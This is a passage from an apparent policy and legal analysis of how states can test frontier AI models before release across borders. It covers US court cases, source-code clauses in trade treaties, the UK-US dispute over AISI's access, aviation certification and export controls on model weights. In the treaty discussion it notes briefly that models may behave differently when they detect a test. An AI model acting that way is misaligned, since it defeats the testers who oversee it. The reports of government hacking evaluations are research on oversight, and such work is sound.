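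The leading US case on state product rules that affect other states is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very tight confinement. It imports almost all its pork, so the cost of rebuilding barns fell on farmers in states such as Iowa. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that rule, because many state laws affect other states and the doctrine the producers relied on, the dormant Commerce Clause, is mainly aimed at states that favour their own businesses over outsiders.

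The ruling greatly helps a state that sets conditions for sales within its borders. If California required a test before anyone could sell a model there, a developer in Texas would be in roughly the same position as the Iowa farmers. But the producers lost by only five to four, and six justices left room to strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. An AI developer could try to show such a burden, perhaps by proving that two states' testing rules conflict.

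*Ross* supports SB 53 less strongly where the law isn't tied to a sale in California. The Court distinguished the pork law from a law that directly regulates out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. Applying SB 53 to the Hangzhou laboratory would come close to that kind of regulation, but applying it to OpenAI or Anthropic would not, because both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

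Federal foreign policy can also limit state law. California once required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. That law, like SB 53, only required disclosure. But SB 53 doesn't single out foreign sales, and a challenger would have to identify a federal foreign policy that it conflicts with.

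### Treaties that protect source code

A trade treaty might restrict Canada or South Korea, although the Commerce Clause doesn't. Several recent agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of foreign software. These agreements are between governments, so a developer that objects to a demand normally has to persuade its home government to bring the dispute.

Suppose the company behind Heron is American, and Canada won't let anyone sell the model until Canadian officials have tested it. The relevant treaty is the USMCA, the 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Article 19.16 bars a member from requiring access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using that software.

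The treaty almost certainly allows the Canadians to test Heron through hosted access, which would show them its answers but never its code. The treaty defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps, and a list of answers isn't one, even if a tester could infer something from the answers about how the model works.

The weights are harder to classify. No programmer wrote them, so they aren't source code in the ordinary sense. The company could reply that the weights determine nearly everything Heron does and are worth far more than the program that runs them, so a clause meant to protect software secrets would be pointless if it left them out. Canada has the better argument on the wording, but a clause's purpose also matters in treaty law. Canada probably couldn't avoid the question by inspecting the weights on the company's own servers, because the clause prohibits requiring "the transfer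 of, or access to" source code, which suggests that "access" covers more than taking a copy.

If the officials also want the program that trained Heron, or the code of its safety filters, they are clearly asking for source code and need an exception. Article 19.16 lets a regulator demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it guards against leaks. Canada would say that testing Heron is a specific examination because it concerns one named model. The United States could answer that if every foreign model must be tested, the examination is routine, and allowing it would leave the rule with little effect. The words "inspection" and "examination" favour Canada somewhat, since regulators often inspect things without suspecting anyone. Canada's case would be weaker if it sent the code to a private laboratory, because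 the exception mentions only regulators and courts. Canada could also invoke the treaty's broader exceptions for protecting human life and for essential security.

If Heron were Japanese, the relevant treaty would be the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose members include Canada, Japan, Australia and Britain. Article 14.17 protects source code but doesn't mention algorithms. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It would therefore protect a chatbot on general sale, but arguably not a model like Mythos, which its developer offers to a short list of partners. Unlike the USMCA, the article has no exception for regulators' investigations, so Canada would have to rely on the pact's general exceptions to demand a mass-market chatbot's code.

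Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask for access to a model "including source code". If Heron were British, Article 207 of the EU-UK trade agreement would in principle forbid a demand for its source code, whether or not the demand was a condition of sale. The agreement makes exceptions for courts and competition authorities, for certification procedures that meet its general exceptions, and for regulators protecting "public safety with regard to users online". The last exception fits a chatbot that gives its users dangerous medical advice, but it fits poorly when a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, because the patients at risk aren't using the model and may not even be online.

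China belongs to none of the three agreements, so they don't protect Chinese developers. Canada, for example, could demand DeepSeek's source code without breaching these clauses.

### Bar to oversight or protection from theft?

Critics think these clauses give away powers that regulators may later need. The law scholar Kristina Irion argues in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that governments need access to source code to hold automated systems to account, and that trade law can narrow that access before legislators have decided what oversight they want. The exceptions mostly suit a regulator who already has a case to investigate, and are less suited to testing a model before release, when nothing has gone wrong yet. The American government came to share some of these worries, and in October 2023 it withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying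 that it needed room to regulate technology companies.

Supporters reply that forced disclosure is dangerous. In 2014 China's banking regulator issued rules that would have required technology suppliers to Chinese banks to hand over source code, then suspended them the next year after foreign companies and governments protested. A government that gets the code for a safety test can pass it to a domestic competitor, or to its own hackers, who can search it for weaknesses. The loss would be much greater if a leading model's weights also leaked. Supporters can also point out that regulators rarely need the code, because they mostly want to know how a model behaves.

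That last point is largely right about testing as governments now do it. CAISI and AISI got their most useful results by attacking models and their safeguards, and these treaties would do little to restrict a state that copied their methods. The point is less convincing about future testing, because models can behave differently when they detect a test, and testers who suspect this will want to examine the weights and perhaps the training code. The clauses would then restrict the tests that a company has most reason to refuse, and a smaller country might give way before any panel ruled. Resisting foreign regulation of American technology is now one of CAISI's listed tasks, so a Canadian official who asked for Heron's training code could expect objections from the US government as well as from the company.

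## The view that testing reaches abroad only by agreement between states

Suppose Canada asks for Heron's training code, and both the company and its home government refuse. Canada can still ban Heron, but then Canadian hospitals lose the model while hackers in other countries can still use it. People who hold a fourth view of pre-release testing conclude that neither state can test adequately alone. The home state controls the model before release, but its testers have little reason to look for harm that would happen only in Canada. They might never try Heron on the patient-records software that Canadian hospitals use, or test its safeguards in Québec French. Canada would want to run those tests, but it can't reach the servers that hold the unreleased model. An agreement between the two governments would give Canada's testers access to it.

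British ministers make a version of this argument. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, saying that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Britain has an unusually strong interest in such a deal because, although AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

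### How Britain lost early access and got it back

AISI's access has always depended on companies' goodwill. Companies agreed at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but a committee of MPs later found that AISI had been unable to test some of them, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The arrangement was working better by summer 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 8 July that AISI was already getting recent leading models before release from developers such as Google DeepMind, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported.

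In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic offered the model only to a group of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to add others, including international partners. Although the Commerce Department had withdrawn its licence requirement for the earlier Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic was still waiting for the US government before serving anyone abroad.

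On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official who told Politico that Washington made the request "because they're American companies" and had the same policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. If so, AISI had already missed the chance to test them before launch.

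The request may not explain Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic's decision, but Politico described a request, and its report came two weeks after the release. However, the official's reference to "every new frontier model" suggests that Washington had applied the policy earlier. Anthropic declined to comment.

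On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. The next day, in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan named no Anthropic or OpenAI model in the statement, and neither government has published the terms of the restored access. By early December, AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, so it had some access to OpenAI's models, though perhaps only after release.

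### What each government wanted

The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that finds software flaws gives its first users a head start on repairing them, and each additional group with access is another possible source of leaks. The June executive order similarly puts the government first and "trusted partners" second. Washington saw this as a question of who got access first, since Britain would eventually get the models too.

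Britain wanted to examine the risks itself before the public faced them. Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own products. Britain also had its own systems to repair. Two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. If the American review lasts until launch day, British testers can't warn anyone before release, and British defenders can start repairs only when attackers start looking for vulnerabilities.

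The two governments had already signed a memorandum on testing in April 2024, under which their institutes would align their methods, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test. But that test was to be on a publicly accessible model, and the announcement included no commitment to Britain about unreleased ones. So the September request apparently broke no agreement, and Britain had no commitment to enforce.

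Britain complained and regained its access within weeks, which can be read as a sign that the alliance worked. But a minister had to lobby a foreign government to recover access that British officials had treated as settled, and Britain is not known to have received any promise that it won't lose access again. A testing body with such insecure access might also hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the White House or an American company, although there is no evidence that AISI has held back for this reason.

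### Would a British law help?

Ministers kept open the option of legislating throughout the dispute. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems they couldn't adequately control. The instruction to developers was only advice, because Britain has no law that would let ministers stop such a release.

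The closest thing to a legal right of access is a government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it modestly, as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and says later regulations will fill in the details. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the opinion writer Smith (2026) thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that don't cooperate. Both descriptions can be right, because a clause can grant wide powers that ministers intend to use narrowly.

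On Smith's reading, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Heron's developer might therefore have to cooperate with British inspectors once a power station in Kent relied on Heron. But this duty depends on supplying an essential service, so it gives Britain no obvious right to see a model that nobody there has used yet.

Byrne's committee wants the government to go further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a statutory power of access and of a power to halt a model's deployment. The committee accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, but Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, much as the EU has done.

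Such a law would be easier to enforce against some developers than others. Google DeepMind, which the American company Alphabet owns, has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a British court could act against staff and property of all three. It would have much less power over a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights and has no British office.

Reynolds objects that Britain might lose access to the models if it passed a law. Constantin notes a Guardian report that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Smith cites some evidence on how developers respond to regulation. Research from the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The gap between Britain and the EU is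 small, and Britain had delays even without an AI statute. Neither figure shows what would happen if Britain demanded an unreleased model that the White House wanted to keep in the United States.

A British statute might have helped Anthropic and OpenAI in September. The White House had only made a request, and the companies could have cited their legal duty to Britain as a reason to decline. But Washington could then have turned the request into an export order, as it did in June, and Britain would still have needed an agreement with the United States.

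### The network of AI institutes

Governments have one multilateral arrangement for AI testing. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI institutes. When the network first met in San Francisco that November, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

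The members' founding statement commits them to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to help countries with less expertise take part. For testing, they intend to develop common methods, run joint exercises and share the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate", so each member decides what to share. No member promises to give another access to a model, and AISI couldn't easily make that promise, because it gets its own access from the companies.

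In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. A later exercise covered ten languages and used models from Mistral and Google. All these models had open weights, so the testers needed no permission from another government. The exercises gave the institutes useful practice in making their results comparable, but didn't address the problem Britain met in September.

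### How aviation authorities use each other's approvals

Aviation regulators have gone much further through mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept an individual aircraft's airworthiness certificate from its state of registration, as long as the standards behind the certificate meet the international minimum.

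For a new type of aircraft, the large authorities use a more cautious procedure called validation. Boeing first applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which checks the design against American rules and oversees the tests. Boeing then seeks approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA concentrates on points where European rules differ and on features that are new or have caused trouble before, rather than repeating all the FAA's work. It can demand changes before it issues its own certificate, but it accepts the FAA's approval of many minor modifications. The FAA follows the same procedure for Airbus aircraft.

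The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this system can fail. Both authorities approved the aircraft in March 2017. A flight-control software function called MCAS pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

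A review panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. EASA had relied on the FAA, so the weak check in the United States also undermined the approval in Europe.

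Foreign authorities then stopped deferring to the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, Europe a day later, and the FAA the day after that. EASA insisted on its own design review and test flights before accepting Boeing's repair. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA, and let pilots silence a false stall warning by a method the FAA did not allow. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

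The agreement between Europe and the United States survived, so supporters of agreements on AI can take some encouragement. EASA could trust the FAA less on one aircraft without abandoning the agreement, and it could always withhold its own certificate. But AISI has no certificate to withhold from a model, and CAISI issues no approval that another country could recognise. Governments would have to create approvals before they could recognise each other's. They would also have to decide whether a result from one setting holds in another.

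The two sides in aviation also depend on each other. If the FAA treated European inspectors badly, Europe could make business harder for Boeing, and Airbus faces the same risk in the United States. Britain has no comparable leverage over the United States in AI. It can offer AISI's skill, which has some value to a US government that spends far less on its own testers, but this evidently didn't prevent the September request.

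### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Aviation also has a way to deal with governments that supervise badly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines. The FAA makes its own assessments against ICAO's standards. If a country falls short, its airlines can't add new services to the United States.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar scheme for AI, in which a new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions. Each government would license and inspect its own companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling them the specialised chips needed to train large models. The scheme excludes military AI, which governments are least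 willing to open to inspection.

Suppose state A has no power to make Heron's developer submit to testing. The organisation refuses to certify A, and B and C close their markets to products that depend on Heron. The developer now has a commercial reason to want stricter supervision at home. C also gains some protection without its own laboratory, because it only has to check whether A has a certificate.

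Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies more on controlling chips. Under this plan, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check national regulatory regimes, and a separate treaty would bar uncertified states from importing the most advanced chips. National regulators might eventually use independent tests to decide whether a company could release a risky model. Belfield argues that chips are a good point of control because many steps in making them involve only one to three companies worldwide. The plan assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on enormous computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

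Trade sanctions would work well against a small country that wanted to host a careless developer, but badly against the United States, which has many of the leading developers and designs most of the chips. American testing is voluntary, so a strict organisation would have to refuse to certify it, and Britain would then have to ban products that its own government and banks rely on. Britain might not qualify either, because its regulators can't demand access to a model or stop its release. The organisation could lower its standards until both countries passed, but C would then learn very little from the certificate.

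Import bans are also hard to enforce. A customs officer can't see whether an engineer used Heron to design a pump. If the weights are public, a company in C can download them, so there is no shipment for an officer to stop.

### Secrecy, unequal capacity and changes of mind

Any agreement to share tests has to deal with secrecy. Because the American benchmark is classified, a foreign government may not know what a model did to count as a covered frontier model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order and the June export directive as part of a broader move to treat access to advanced models as a matter of national security. Intelligence services can share secrets with close allies, but this excludes most of the states where the models are used. Britain's cyber bill would similarly restrict international information sharing, according to Telecompaper,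 to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to the network of institutes but not to these groups. The restriction may not cover AISI's test results, but it suggests which countries Britain trusts.

The worry about leaks is reasonable, especially if foreign testers want the weights, but keeping allies out doesn't make a model safe from theft. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Allied testers could also use hosted access, which reveals much less than a copy of the weights.

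States also differ widely in their capacity to test models. Britain can check an American result, but a country with three specialists mostly has to trust it. For that country, mutual recognition means accepting other countries' tests, including their choices about which languages and local systems to leave out. A laboratory shared by several smaller states could help, but its members would still have to persuade the developers' home states to give it access.

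The hardest problem arises when the home state changes its mind. No court could have ordered the White House to withdraw its September request. A treaty would give Britain a stronger claim, but an American judge might not enforce it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation binds the United States internationally without automatically becoming law that its courts apply. Congress would have to write the British right of access into a statute.

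Supporters can fairly answer that most international agreements work without a court to enforce them. A treaty could require notice before either side suspended access, which would give AISI time to finish tests it had begun. It could also list the emergencies that justify a suspension, so that an official would have to claim one of them. Breaking the treaty would have worse consequences for the US government than withdrawing a favour, but they might not be enough to deter it, because Britain currently has little it could withhold in return.

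### The talks between Washington and Beijing

An Anglo-American treaty would do nothing about Chinese models. *Guardrails for growth* warns that Chinese open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released, so they could become widely embedded in Britain's economy. A wider agreement would need to include both the United States and China.

The United States and China discussed AI in the autumn of 2026. Axios reported in September that, after a summit, the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account included keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed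 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

None of these announcements gives either country a right to test the other's models or see its test results. An incident channel could be valuable, for instance if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital in the other, but officials would use it after the damage had begun. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has called for testing before release to become the norm. The easiest first step for Washington and Beijing would probably be to compare testing methods, since neither side would have to hand over a model. Even this would take some work, because China's filing tests seem to concentrate on political content and the American benchmark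 is secret. For now, each country can examine the other's open-weight models without asking, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but has to wait for the rest to go on sale.

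## Where the comparison with export controls fails

American officials turned to export law in June 2026 partly because an export order can take effect the day it is issued, while treaties take years. Whether they had the legal power to do so is still in dispute. But even under a perfectly drafted statute, export control might be a poor way to govern AI models. The comparison works well if officials fear that someone will steal the model or pass it on, but much less well if they fear what people will do with its answers.

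### Weights can be exported

Model weights are a file, which someone can copy onto a drive and carry to Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first American control on weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration. The bureau pointed out that thieves can send stolen weights anywhere in the world instantly.

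The rule added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, officials can't determine a model's abilities from its file, so they used training computation as a proxy they considered reasonable. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The National Law Review explained that officials would have presumed approval for a group of close partners, including Canada and Japan, and refusal for all other countries.

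The rule didn't apply to open-weight models, because American export law doesn't cover published technology. It also put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, because BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting people around the world keep using the models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials criticized the rule for burdening companies and demoting dozens of countries to "second-tier status". But Commerce had only promised not to enforce the rule, which was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision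 by GAO, Congress's audit office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

So when the commerce secretary restricted foreign use of Fable and Mythos in June 2026, the only general American rule on exporting AI models was still on the books, and it had deliberately stopped short of hosted access. Since November no entry on the control list has named model weights, although they are the part of an AI model that export law suits best. (Other export rules, such as those on embargoed countries, still apply to them.)

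### Hosted access leaves the weights at home

When a doctor in Toronto asks Heron a question, a server in Oregon receives it and sends back an answer. The doctor never receives the model, so this would not be an export under BIS's old advisory opinions. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that a new rule of November 2026 narrows this view but does not overturn it.

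That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will supply a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units on the bureau's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The bureau thus regulates remote use by licensing an object that crosses a border, but no such object crosses a border if Heron runs on chips in Oregon.

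Some American developers keep copies of their models abroad because nearby servers give customers faster service. Sending a copy to Frankfurt is an export of weights. If one dentist in Lyon uses the Frankfurt copy and another uses a copy in Oregon, they get the same answers and can't tell where they came from, but only the first dentist's service depends on an export. This distinction makes sense for a government worried that a burglar could steal the weights from the Frankfurt building, but not for one worried about hacking, because both dentists could ask for the same attack code.

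### Who gets the model and what it can do

An export licensing officer wants to know who will receive an item and where, while a tester examines what the item does, whoever has it. Export control lists do describe goods by what they can do, but once officials have classified an item, they decide whether to license it mostly on the basis of the destination and the customer.

A test in July 2026 illustrates the difference. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Companies in the United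 States and abroad can use these findings to prepare their defences.

Testing and export licensing also lead to different remedies. If a test shows that a safeguard fails, the obvious response is to repair it. Refusing an export licence keeps the product from foreigners but leaves the fault in place for everyone at home, including criminals.

Still, identity matters for some dangers. A foreign intelligence service could do more with a powerful hacking model than an amateur could, and a government has good reason to keep such a model from it. But nationality is a poor guide to who works for an intelligence service. A company's use of its account, including whether its requests look like preparations for an attack, is better evidence. Tech Policy Press notes that a policy aimed at use makes AI companies responsible for monitoring their customers and judging their intentions. That is a large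 responsibility for a private company, and export licensing offers little guidance on how to carry it out.

### Control lists and changing models

Export officials prefer measurable specifications because a company can compare its product with a number and know whether it needs a licence. The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was meant to give AI developers that certainty. However, the figure is the same for Fable and Mythos, although Anthropic judged only one of them safe enough for general sale. The figure also did not change when Anthropic added the filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique.

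Models' abilities also change faster than rules. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company. In eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on the attack to completing more than half of it, and a full attempt cost about £65. BIS took just as long to delete 4E091 after announcing that it would. Even for chips, which take years to design, BIS adopted major controls in October 2022, rewrote them a year later and amended them repeatedly in 2024.

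A better list could name abilities instead of computation. The classified cyber benchmark under the June 2026 executive order works this way, and BIS could in principle require a licence for any model that scores above a set threshold. But someone would have to test every model to find out whether the list covered it, and test it again after each important change. The export control would then depend on the quality of the testing, and a foreign customer would still want to know what the testers had found.

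### Ninety minutes and ninety days

The comparison understates a home state's power in one respect. A chip that has reached a warehouse in Malaysia is hard to get back. When BIS changed the rules for chips in November 2026, it gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. The new rule relies partly on foreign owners choosing to obey it, and BIS threatened consequences, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion. In June, by contrast, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026), and the company could do so without any customer's cooperation.

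The customer can therefore lose more than the word "export" suggests, because a hospital, for example, may have built Heron into its daily work by the time the service stops. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy when Fable and Mythos became unavailable.

This also weakens the case for testing hosted models before release. Review before shipment is the government's best chance to prevent harm from a chip, but officials can still intervene after a hosted model launches. A mistake made before launch therefore matters less, although officials can't take back attack code that the model has already written. Review before release would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can contain a published file. For the same reason, it makes sense that the 2025 rule exempted them, but the exemption leaves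 export controls weakest for these models. The June letter, by contrast, restricted two models that their developer could switch off at any time.

### Foreign products that depend on an American model

American export law can apply to goods made abroad with American technology. In June 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and car software meant for the Chinese company Huawei. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had made them with equipment and components derived from American technology. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that this was enough for the products to need American licences. A related rule covers foreign goods when controlled American parts or software make up more than a certain share of their value, usually a quarter.

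These rules can be extended to cover weights. The 2025 rule included a provision on weights trained abroad with controlled chips, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces. The rule also covered further training of such models. If a Toronto company built Heron's weights into a recruitment program and sold copies in Minsk, officials could treat the weights as an American component.

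But suppose the Toronto program only sends each job application to Heron over the internet and displays the answer. The program may be useless without Heron, but it contains no part of Heron. The company could switch to a French model, and its customers might not notice. The government's best argument would be that the regulations define the "direct product" of American software to include services, so a ranking of job applicants might count. Even then, the rule would apply only if Heron itself were on the relevant list.

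In practice the government could avoid the argument by ordering Heron's developer to close the Toronto company's account, but customers in Winnipeg would lose the program as well as those in Minsk. A component rule is at least meant to separate forbidden sales from permitted ones, whereas the developer may not know who the program's final users are.

### Licences for foreign testers

If foreign access to a model is an export, then access for a foreign government's testers is an export too. The June letter was meant to make Fable safer, but on its face it would have required a licence for access by the British officials who had been testing the model's safeguards by attacking them a few weeks earlier.

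Commerce could solve this with a standing exemption for allied testers, much as the 2025 rule waived the licence requirement for some regular employees of companies from close partner countries. Britain would probably qualify, but Kenya might not, even though Kenyan hospitals use the same models. Washington could also withdraw the exemption, so a licence would make the kind of dependence Britain complained of in September permanent.

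China could also use the theory against the United States. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, so the testers may well have accessed a hosted version. If China treated such access as an export, it could require a licence before Americans tested a Chinese model. For now, China's commerce ministry says that access through an API is not an export, and American testers benefit if it maintains that position.

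### Encryption and the two browsers

The United States has reviewed encryption software before export for decades. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> times as many, far too many for anyone to try them all.

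In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, while companies wanted to sell software abroad. A 1992 compromise let companies get quick approval to export mass-market programs if the keys were 40 bits or shorter.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore produced two versions. The domestic one used 128-bit keys. The international one also created a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, leaving only 40 for an eavesdropper to guess. When Netscape began offering the stronger version for download in 1996, users had to declare that they were entitled to it. Many Americans didn't bother and used the weaker version, so the export rule also reduced security within the United States.

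The weaker version was soon broken. In July 1995 the American programmer Hal Finney published an encrypted Netscape session and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, found the key in August after eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Volunteers on the internet broke a second challenge that month in about 32 hours. On 28 January 1997, in a contest that used a different cipher, the Berkeley graduate student Ian Goldberg found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 idle workstations. His machines tried about 100 billion keys an hour, so they could have tried all 1.1 trillion possible keys in about eleven hours.

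Officials raised the limit slowly. At the end of 1996 they moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control, and began allowing 56-bit keys for companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling encryption that American companies couldn't export. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. An Australian programmer gave away a tool called Fortify that added strong encryption to the international version of the Netscape browser.

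The government largely gave up the limit on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to private customers in all but seven countries, after a single technical review. They sent BIS a description of the product's encryption, with a copy to a coordinator at the NSA, and could normally begin exporting after 30 days unless officials told them otherwise. Later that year BIS dropped the wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. In 2010 it let companies classify most ordinary products themselves.

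### What the encryption precedent supports

The later system is good evidence for the home-state view. A government reviewed software before foreign customers could get it, and the review bound every exporter under published rules. Companies adapted without much trouble. They knew what to submit and when they could ship, which no developer knew in June 2026. The voluntary American scheme for AI has borrowed some of the system's features, including a period of up to 30 days and a central role for the NSA.

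The US government used the earlier system to try to keep strong encryption at home after other countries had learned to produce it, so American companies lost sales and foreigners got it elsewhere. The damage also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers into accepting another type of weak key from the export era, which many websites still supported. Breaking one took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing.

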